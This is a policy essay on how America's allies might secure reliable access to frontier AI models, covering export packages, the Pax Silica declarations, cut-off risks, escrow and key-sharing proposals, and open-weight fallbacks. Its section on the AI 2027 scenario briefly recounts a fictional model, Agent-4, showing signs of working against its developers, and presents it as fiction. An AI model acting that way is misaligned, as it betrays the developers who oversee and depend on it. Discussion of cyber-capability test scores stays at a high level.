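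That would give Emirati users API access from a nearby data centre, so their requests would travel a shorter distance and they could more easily keep their data in the country. They would be no safer from an American order, because OpenAI and Oracle would have to obey it in Abu Dhabi too.

OpenAI would also have to protect the weights from its landlord, G42, which has close ties to the Emirati state. G42 would have less opportunity to copy the weights than the host of an isolated copy, since American staff would run the machines and could monitor them from abroad. The public terms do not describe how the weights would be protected.

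The Emirati authorities can already use American models without waiting for Stargate. Abu Dhabi's app for government services, TAMM, uses OpenAI models through Microsoft's cloud. The government also has a research institute that publishes the Falcon models, whose weights anyone can download. Falcon is weaker than the best American models, but no foreign government can switch it off.

In June 2026, one person gave the Financial Times a list of countries with new Project Glasswing members, and it included no Gulf state. The list may have been incomplete, but it provides no evidence that paying for a campus had given the Emirates priority over older allies for access to Mythos, one of the most restricted models.

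Stargate UAE was the first project of OpenAI for Countries, a programme the company launched in May 2025. OpenAI offers to help a country build data centres, adapt ChatGPT to its language and public services, and set up a fund for local start-ups. The country pays part of the cost and also invests in OpenAI's data centres in the United States. OpenAI said it would coordinate these deals with the American government. It announced more data-centre projects in Norway in July 2025 and in Britain that September. It presented the British project as a way to run its models on local computers for work where the location matters legally, much like its offer to German public bodies through SAP.

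### A menu of American AI

Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025 to sell this kind of arrangement more widely. Consortia of companies assemble complete AI systems, and American officials offer foreign governments and businesses a choice of approved packages. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out five layers that every package must include.

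| Layer | What it includes | Who may supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips, servers, storage, networks and cloud services | Usually at least 51 per cent American content by value |
| Data | Systems that collect, prepare and label data | Any company without disqualifying ties to a country of concern, such as China |
| Models | AI models and systems | A company at least 51 per cent American-owned, with an exception for some open models |
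| Security | Protection for the models and other systems | Same as for data |
| Applications | Software for particular uses, including defence and public administration | Same as for data |

An American company must lead each consortium. Foreign companies can join, but they can normally supply a closed model only if Americans own most of the company that developed it. The department can make an exception when a package is for the foreign company's own country. France's Mistral could therefore supply a closed model to France but not to Germany. An open Mistral model could go to Germany if an American company deployed and supported it. Chinese open models cannot be part of any package.

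The call for proposals lets each consortium decide who will own and operate the system it sells. A buyer might get a data centre of its own or only an account with an American cloud company. Salesforce's package, for example, runs on the company's own cloud and combines its xGen models with models from other suppliers (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*).

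The Commerce Department received 78 applications by the deadline of 30 June 2026 and named the first 33 consortia on 16 November. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, because the administration now calls AI "super intelligence". Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* counts 19 lead companies, several of which lead more than one consortium. On 30 November the department opened a second route for companies pursuing a particular foreign deal. These companies need to supply only the layers the customer wants.

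Selected companies get help from American diplomats, faster export licence reviews and priority referrals for government finance. The Export-Import Bank, which lends to foreign buyers of American goods, launched its own AI initiative in May, according to Pillsbury. Cheap loans could matter more than licences to an ally that cannot pay for a data centre up front. But the department states that selection does not guarantee an export licence.

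### What the June order did to the offer

The department had asked companies for "standing" packages, offered on an ongoing basis. In the last weeks before the deadline, it cut off every foreign user's access to Anthropic's newest models. A customer whose package relied on Fable 5 would have lost the model for 18 days while still paying for the chips, the data centre and the staff.

A technology industry source told Axios that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could disable it. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, thought that the benefits of joining the programme remained and that the order might be a one-off. But he said companies would need to plan for losing a layer of their package without warning. A White House spokesman defended the order as part of balancing innovation against national security.

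The 78 applications show that sellers were still interested, though many had presumably been preparing their bids since April. They are little evidence of interest among buyers, who carry most of the risk of a cut-off. Anthropic seems to have stayed in favour. Shortly before the November announcement, the Wall Street Journal expected it to be among the companies chosen, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen*.

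A second closed model in the package would protect a customer against an order to one company but not against a broader order, because under the ownership rule almost every closed model on offer comes from a majority-American company. A cautious ally should therefore ask for an open model as the backup.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica is a coalition led by the US State Department to secure the supply of chips, minerals, energy and other inputs to AI. The United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed its founding declaration on 12 December 2025. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries after the June 2026 summit, plus the European Union and Taiwan. Bean calls the coalition the best-placed group of its kind but notes complaints that it is unfocused, centres on American interests and lacks Canada.

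At that summit, 35 economies also signed a statement on AI policy, committing themselves to "pro-growth policies over strict regulations", in the words of MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). This was potentially a large concession for the EU, which has the most extensive AI law of any ally. A few days later, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that European legislation was "not up for negotiation", according to Axios.

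The EU joined Pax Silica on 23 June, while its citizens were still cut off from Fable 5, so membership did not come with access to the best models. Regnier said on 1 July that the Commission had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and looked forward to more talks with Anthropic about getting Mythos. His statement casts doubt on the mid-June report that Anthropic had already given the Commission access.

On 15 November the seven founders, India, Qatar and the Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the text. The signatories agreed that two kinds of things need protection:

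- **Sensitive technologies** are goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains, if a hostile actor could use them to gain a military, intelligence or economic advantage, or if their misuse could threaten the signatories' security.
- **Critical infrastructure** includes ports, communications networks, energy systems and digital platforms that those supply chains depend on.

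The declaration does not mention model weights, though they seem to count as a sensitive technology. If so, the signatories agreed to guard weights but did not promise to share them. The preamble recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but none of the commitments gives a signatory the right to use a model, buy a chip or get notice before a cut-off. The declaration is also not legally binding.

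The signatories also planned five working groups, on innovation policy, the use of AI in important industries, supply chains, secure hubs for trade and investment, and AI security. Delegates discussed what the groups could deliver in six months, according to *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), a report by the Emirati state news agency WAM. The published themes do not include guaranteed access to models, but an ally that wants it could raise it in the AI security group.

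Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the declaration the following week, according to the Financial Times report cited by A News. There is no clear public confirmation that any of them did. Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”* reports that Brussels had earlier objected to vague definitions, to the term "superintelligence" and to possible effects on its freedom to regulate. The declaration addresses at least the terminology, with a footnote saying that some participants take "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence.

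Signing did not protect every partner from American export controls. Four days after Singapore signed, a new American licence requirement for advanced chips going there took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The same rule threatened to immediately disrupt Israeli chip designers that Washington had not already approved. Qatar did better, reaching an agreement that month to allow the export of tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Partners seem to get most of what they want through separate deals with Washington rather than through the agreements they sign together.

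### Do these deals keep partners close?

Helberg said in remarks published by the Hudson Institute that American-led systems must become "the global default". The idea is that a country will find it expensive to switch to Chinese alternatives once it has built its data centres around American chips, trained its engineers on American software and moved its public services to American models. Washington can then influence how that country uses AI, and American companies earn money to develop the next models.

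G42 is the best evidence for this. It gave up Chinese suppliers and investments to get American technology, a bigger commitment than signing a declaration. But it did so before most of the chips arrived, when Washington had the most to withhold. K2 Think shows that a partner can run Chinese models on American hardware, so buying the chips does not tie a country to the rest of the American system.

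The Emirates gains leverage as its data centres fill up. Washington can refuse to supply new chips, but it cannot easily take back those already in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirates controls the land and electricity. American companies with thousands of customers there would lobby against a dispute. But chips wear out and become outdated within several years, so the Emirates would still need American supplies. I think Washington keeps the stronger position as long as no other country can sell comparable chips in large numbers, though using that leverage would increasingly harm American interests.

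Leaks are the more immediate risk. Business Today reported in November that Trump had ordered a crackdown on companies suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China illegally, the third time he had approved such action that year. Chips installed on a guarded campus are harder to steal than chips passing through a chain of small distributors, and American operators would notice missing machines. A Chinese company could still rent computing power there through a front company. The November rule is meant to stop large rentals like this by requiring data centres and chip exporters to check who owns their customers. The theft of frontier weights would be much worse than chip theft or covert rentals, because a thief could copy the weights without removing anything.

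Older allies have a different complaint, that they are being asked to give something in return for what allies used to share. The Spanish outlet infoLibre, in *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica*, called the EU's membership an advanced form of vassalage. At a summit in Paris, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that both the United States and China had restricted access to leading technology. The leaders of Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands signed a pledge there to build up European AI, according to CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos*. Helberg expected the same three countries to sign his declaration.

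The complaint is only partly fair. Germany can generally buy advanced chips without the licences that the Emirates has had to bargain for, and organisations in several European countries were reportedly using Mythos when none in the Gulf states were known to be. The June order also made no exception for the Emirates. Washington mostly sold computing power in the Gulf, and it has not publicly promised any partner, old or new, lasting access to the best models.

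Europe's hedging is a reasonable response to that. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company that sells an alternative to American models, told Axios that governments had decided to join Pax Silica, work with American suppliers where they could and "build around what we can't". The Emirates also wants more certainty. Omran Sharaf, the assistant foreign minister who attended the San Francisco signing, told Axios after the June order that trusted partners should help design controls on AI, so that they could apply similar standards and not have rules imposed on them.

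## Proposals for a lasting arrangement among allies

Researchers have proposed arrangements that would oblige Washington to keep allies supplied with the best models, or at least make a cut-off slower and harder. The researchers disagree about what allies should receive and what they should offer in return. Every proposal also has to deal with the fact that the provider wants to be able to end access, while the ally wants to be sure that it won't.

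### Why share at all

The simplest reason to share frontier models with allies is common defence. Allies hold American secrets and run networks that connect to American ones, so a break-in at a British ministry can hurt the United States too. Woodward and Rogoyski compare a country without frontier models to an underfunded organisation that runs old computer systems and cannot improve its defences as its attackers get better.

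A government can also use access to win support for safety rules and for limits on the spread of dangerous models. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) suggest tying access to compliance with safety protocols, and expect such partnerships to help enforce export controls. They also warn that a powerful state could use sharing to push a weaker one into adopting policies against its own interests. Once the weaker state relies on access, the stronger one can easily threaten to withdraw it.

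Giving allies access might also persuade them not to build rival models. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommended supporting access to useful AI applications abroad, partly to reduce demand for sovereign frontier computing. Fewer frontier programmes would mean fewer places to steal weights from and less pressure to cut corners in a race. But if the United States rewards countries for giving up their programmes, others may start one to get the same reward.

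The last purpose is to keep one government or company from holding too much power. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that a leader would struggle to plan a surprise move with advanced AI if several governments had to know about each training run. This works only if allies can object and know what the project is doing, and they would learn very little about it from API access alone.

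None of these purposes requires sharing with everyone. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a "strategy of control" that would keep the most advanced AI within a small group of American allies, which would certainly include the other Five Eyes countries.

### Benefit-sharing and power-sharing

Writers on AI governance distinguish benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power between provider and recipient roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which changes it. Monitored access to a model is usually benefit-sharing, while handing over the weights or giving an ally a veto over how the provider trains and uses its next model is power-sharing.

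Even API access may give an ally new power, because Anthropic's Mythos models can find software flaws for the ally's spies as well as for its defenders. A provider can adjust how much power it shares in several ways.

| Lever | What the provider does | What it costs the ally |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Offers a model built for one job, such as planning hospital supplies | Uses that nobody planned for |
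| Age | Offers a model one to three generations old | Protection against attackers with newer models |
| Restrictions | Trains the model to refuse some requests, or filters its answers | Legitimate work that resembles misuse |
| Monitoring | Watches use as it happens, or audits it later | Secrecy |
| Speed | Limits how fast the model runs, or how many copies run at once | Large or urgent jobs |
| Revocability | Keeps the weights, so that it can end access | Certainty |

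The number of copies an ally can run at once can matter as much as the choice of model. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours to break into AISI's hardest simulated network. An ally running a test of that length on 1,000 real networks would need about 64 days with ten copies at once, but less than a day with 1,000.

An older model may be worth little to an ally that can use open models instead. In the simulated attacks on a company network, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps in the spring, and the open Chinese model Kimi K3 averaged 17 in July. The test conditions may have differed, but an ally would have little reason to make concessions for a closed model that performs no better than a free one.

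A country with a serious AI programme is unlikely to close it in exchange for an API account that it could lose the following week, so a provider that wants a concession that large may have to share power.

### Chips for Peace

In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower proposed to promote peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) adapts the idea to frontier AI. Members would hold their own developers to common safety standards and share the benefits of AI with countries that would otherwise gain little. Members would also keep high-risk models, and the chips needed to build them, from states outside the agreement. The benefits would compensate members for the cost of regulation, and the controls would stop outsiders from undercutting members with looser rules.

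An international body would negotiate the standards, and each member would write them into its own law. Inspectors and other members would check compliance, as they do under existing agreements on nuclear energy and money laundering. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and losing access to frontier chips and software. The threat was serious in 2024, because the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contributed more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain.

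O'Keefe wants benefits that are generous enough to attract members but "robust to their defection", so that a country cannot leave the agreement and keep the shared assets. Subsidised API access meets that condition, unlike a transfer of weights.

The proposal covers defection by the provider in much less detail. O'Keefe suggests procedures to restrain powerful members from acting alone on export controls, but the other members could hardly expel the United States from an agreement that depends on American models. A rule against defecting recipients would not have helped the foreign users whom Washington cut off in June 2026.

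O'Keefe also acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to verify compliance at an acceptable cost, and that governments may enforce the rules less strictly on their own military projects. The benefits would go mostly to poorer countries, so Germany or Japan would join mainly for the safety rules and would still need a separate promise of access for their defence agencies.

### A joint allied project

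Belfield proposes that allies help build the model. He expects a single frontier training run to cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade if past trends continue, and the computers for it to cost roughly ten times as much. Few companies could pay that alone. The United States and its allies would jointly order the next generation of chips and hire private companies to train a model on them. The computers would be in the United States, where its national security agencies would guard them. If this pilot project worked, the partners would decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger one.

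The partners would then have to choose how to distribute the model. They could offer API access from a central site, which would make theft and misuse easier to prevent. Or they could send the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country, which could serve local users faster and adapt the model to their needs. Belfield compares this second option to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations under international inspection. The comparison makes the option look safer than it is, because inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing it, but a thief can copy model weights and leave the original in place.

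For an ally that fears being cut off, the choice between API access and an isolated copy matters more than any other part of the plan, because only the isolated copy would leave it with a working model.

Formal membership would not guarantee an ally continued access. Belfield expects the American government to make the main decisions, consulting allies, who could always leave. He compares the arrangement to the Joint Strike Fighter programme, which produced the F-35. Turkey was a partner, and its companies made parts for the aircraft. The United States still removed it from the programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system, and its F-35s never reached Turkey.

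Allies would bring resources to the project, including Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese factories, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. In principle they could take these elsewhere and build their own model. Belfield considers that a weak threat, mainly because the East Asian allies rely on American protection against China.

He rates an allied project, on his own judgement, as more legitimate, safer and harder to misuse than a private or purely American one, but less feasible than either. In the final stages the allied project would get the best chips first and absorb its private rivals, leaving perhaps one frontier programme instead of four. That would undermine the aim of limiting concentrated power, and an ally unhappy with the terms could no longer turn to another American supplier.

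### Guarantees with a local fallback

Woodward and Rogoyski assume that most countries will remain dependent on foreign models and try to make that dependence less dangerous. They want allies to negotiate published criteria for cutting off access, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies, and remedies if the provider breaks its commitments. They also want American export packages to include enforceable guarantees of continued service.

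At home, governments would encourage organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably under different producer governments, with an open-weight model in a domestic data centre as a fallback. The organisations would regularly practise switching to the fallback. The two producer governments are the United States and China, so many defence ministries would have to rely on a second American supplier and the open model. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that a June 2026 presidential memorandum similarly directs US national security agencies to use diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

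Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) proposes that allies, in return for better access, commit to common cybersecurity standards, report incidents, check who uses the models and limit onward transfers. Washington would cut off access only in emergencies. These terms would address some American security concerns, and a careful government should already be doing most of what they require of allies.

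A guarantee would also have to state how much service an ally gets. In *Cut Off*, Leicht argues that frontier access will be scarce even without a ban, because every additional user takes up chips that developers are short of. He thinks Washington may give American companies first claim on what is available. An ally with legal permission to use a model could then still be served last. A heavy user such as NATO would need a guaranteed volume and speed as well as permission.

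### The allies in AI 2027

The forecast *AI 2027* (2025) includes a short story in which sharing with allies goes badly. As fiction, it is not evidence of how governments will behave, but it makes an argument about older models.

In May 2027, America's allies know little about Agent-3, the newest model from the fictional company OpenBrain. The company had promised to share models with Britain's AISI before deployment, but it counts only external release as deployment, and it is using Agent-3 internally. In August the White House wants goodwill in case of a conflict, so it gives the Five Eyes allies limited API access to some separate copies of Agent-3. OpenBrain has Agent-4 by September, and a leak in October reveals the model and signs that it is working against its developers. The allies are furious to learn that Washington had placated them with obsolete models, and European leaders demand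 a pause.

The scenario suggests that sharing an older model earns goodwill only while the recipient believes the model is close to the best. By September the fictional company is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress each week, so a model can become obsolete within days. Progress in 2026 was much slower, and an ally could reasonably value a model several months old for routine work.

A promise to share models before release leaves a loophole, because a developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it. An agreement could require the developer to notify testers when it first puts a new model to substantial internal use.

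### Why revocable access is hard to promise

API access lets a provider respond quickly to a stolen login, a dangerous new use or a hostile change of government. But because the provider can end access easily, an ally has little reason to trust a promise to maintain it. The ally may also have to make concessions in advance, such as closing its own AI programme or removing Chinese equipment, and cannot easily reverse them if the provider breaks its promise.

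This is a serious problem even between governments that trust each other. Suppose an ally puts the chance of a cut-off at 5 per cent in any one year, and the years are independent. Over ten years, the chance of at least one cut-off is:

1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40, or 40 per cent

If the chance of a cut-off is 10 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in ten years is 65 per cent. An ally could therefore think a cut-off unlikely this year and still refuse to build a weapons system with a ten-year life around the model.

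The provider can also make the service worse without ending it, by slowing the model or replacing it with a weaker one. The ally may not know which model produced the answers it receives. A technical body such as AISI could run the same tests every month and catch a large decline, though small changes would be harder to spot.

### Ways to make the promise stronger

A treaty would legally require continued access. But two-thirds of the US Senate would have to approve it, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. A treaty would probably also need an exception for national security, which was the Commerce Department's ground for acting in June. An ordinary US law might do more if it barred the department from cutting off named allies without notice. Neither a treaty nor such a law would make a company keep offering a model it wanted to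 retire.

Notice periods would give allies the months they need to replace a model. Ninety days would be five times as long as the June order lasted. But officials who believe a spy is using a model will not wait 90 days to cut off access. A better rule would let them suspend one account or agency immediately but require notice before they cut off a whole country. The American government would have to agree to this rule, because a developer must obey an export order regardless of its contract.

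Under an escrow arrangement, a neutral body would hold an encrypted copy of the weights and release it to the ally if the provider broke the agreement. The trigger might be a suspension of more than 30 days without evidence of misuse by the ally. The provider would stay in control as long as it honoured the agreement. The escrow body would have to be outside the United States, because the US government could otherwise order it to keep the copy locked, so the government would have to let the weights leave the country in advance. The developer would also have to deposit each new version, and every deposit would be another target for thieves. Without regular deposits, the ally might receive a model too old for cyber defence.

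The allies could also share control of the decryption keys that an isolated copy needs to run. Cryptographers can split a key among several holders so that a chosen number of them can rebuild it, while any smaller group learns nothing about it. If *n* countries hold one share each and starting the model takes *k* shares, any *n* − *k* + 1 countries can block it by refusing to contribute theirs.

If the United States and Australia each hold a share and the model needs both shares to run, either country can block it. If Japan gets a third share and any two are enough, blocking the model takes two refusals, so Australia and Japan can run it over American objections. No division of the shares can both give Washington a veto and guarantee Australia access. They could compromise by letting Washington pause the model alone for 30 days and requiring a second country's agreement to extend the pause.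 Even that would work only if the hardware kept the ally from extracting the weights.

Leicht proposes an arrangement based on mutual dependence, which would rely on self-interest more than on law. Allies would offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. If a company broke the deal, the ally could cut off the power and leave the company with an expensive, idle data centre. If Washington broke it, the companies would lobby against their own government.

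This could make Washington hesitate before imposing a long ban, but it would do little to prevent a sudden one, because officials can issue an order before lobbyists can respond. Cutting the power would also hurt the ally's own customers. Small countries may have nothing that American companies need, so they would have to bargain as a group. Chicago Policy Review notes that the more indispensable a foreign supplier becomes, the more pressure Washington feels to develop a domestic alternative.

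All these remedies depend on the United States still caring about the penalty. If advanced AI gave it overwhelming military and economic power, it might be able to break any agreement without serious consequences. An ally can limit this risk by moving in stages. It might pause its own AI programme but keep the staff and computers until the provider has honoured the agreement for several years.

### Two precedents: GPS and nuclear sharing

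The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and after that it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the possibility of losing access was enough to make even friendly countries want an alternative. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, partly because of this fear and partly because European governments wanted business for their space industries. Improving the GPS signal did not remove the fear, because the United States could reverse the decision.

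Building a Galileo for AI would be much harder. A navigation satellite works for more than a decade, while a frontier model falls behind within months, so allies would have to keep paying for new ones. GPS satellites also broadcast to everyone, and serving another receiver costs nothing extra. Each customer of an AI model uses scarce chips, and the provider can cut off one customer without disconnecting the rest. This makes a selective cut-off easier than with GPS and may make American promises even less credible.

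A shared alternative can also exclude former partners. British companies helped build Galileo, but Britain lost access to Galileo's encrypted government service after leaving the European Union. A European frontier model could cause similar disputes.

British-American nuclear cooperation is a more encouraging precedent for allies. British scientists worked on the American atomic bomb during the Second World War, but the United States stopped sharing nuclear weapons technology in 1946. Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In July 1958 the two countries signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which let them exchange weapon designs and let Britain buy a submarine reactor. The agreement is still in force, and in 2024 the two governments made permanent the parts that had needed periodic renewal.

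The United States was willing to share so much partly because Britain had shown that it could build nuclear weapons alone. It also shared knowledge that it could not take back, which made the arrangement easier to rely on. Britain still depends on the United States for the missiles that carry its warheads. If American support ended, Britain could keep using its existing missiles for some time, much as an ally could keep running an isolated copy of a model.

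Few allies could earn the same treatment in AI, since most have no frontier model of their own to show Washington. The two governments could also restrict bomb designs to a small number of cleared staff, whereas an AI model is useful because thousands of people can work with it. A weapon design can last for decades, but an ally would need new models every year. The models also belong to private companies, which would expect payment and some control over how allies used them. The 1958 agreement is therefore a better guide to sharing with one or two close military partners than with all of NATO.

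### Open-weight models as a fallback

An ally can avoid much of this bargaining by downloading an open-weight model, which no government can switch off. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 is a good guide to what such a model can do. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps in the simulated attack on a company, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It scored 32 per cent on the test of recent browser flaws, compared with 24 per cent for the best earlier open model. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, which helps legitimate testers and criminals equally.

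The overall cyber score is uncertain because it came from only 41 tasks. Ordinary customers use the American models with safeguards on, so they might also find the gap smaller than the testers did.

Leicht, writing in the spring, puts fast followers such as China's DeepSeek six to nine months behind the best closed models. AISI's estimate for cyber tasks is slightly lower, at four to seven months. In February, AISI put the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks that models can complete at 4.7 months. At that rate, the best closed models can complete cyber tasks about 1.8 times as long as fast followers can if the lag is four months, and 3.8 times as long if it is nine.

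Leicht reports that some of the followers' success depends on distillation, and he expects American developers to restrict access to stop it. If they succeed, open models could fall further behind closed ones just as allies find the closed ones harder to get.

An ally also needs computers to run the model. Moonshot AI, which developed Kimi K3, recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips working together. The 4,000 chips SAP plans for its German government cloud would be enough for 62 such groups, which means many allies could afford a useful service. Allies would also need staff to check the model for hidden weaknesses and add their own safeguards.

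The supply of open models has political risks too. In July 2026 the US government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and others signed a statement defending open weights as necessary for cyber defence, while OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly argued for limits on the Chinese models. The Chinese government could also stop its companies from releasing future models. For this reason Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights and keep enough computers to run them, rather than rely on a hosted service that someone else could shut down.

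A stored model can handle some defensive tasks, such as reviewing code and sorting security alerts. It also strengthens the ally's position in negotiations, because Washington has to offer something better than what the ally already has.
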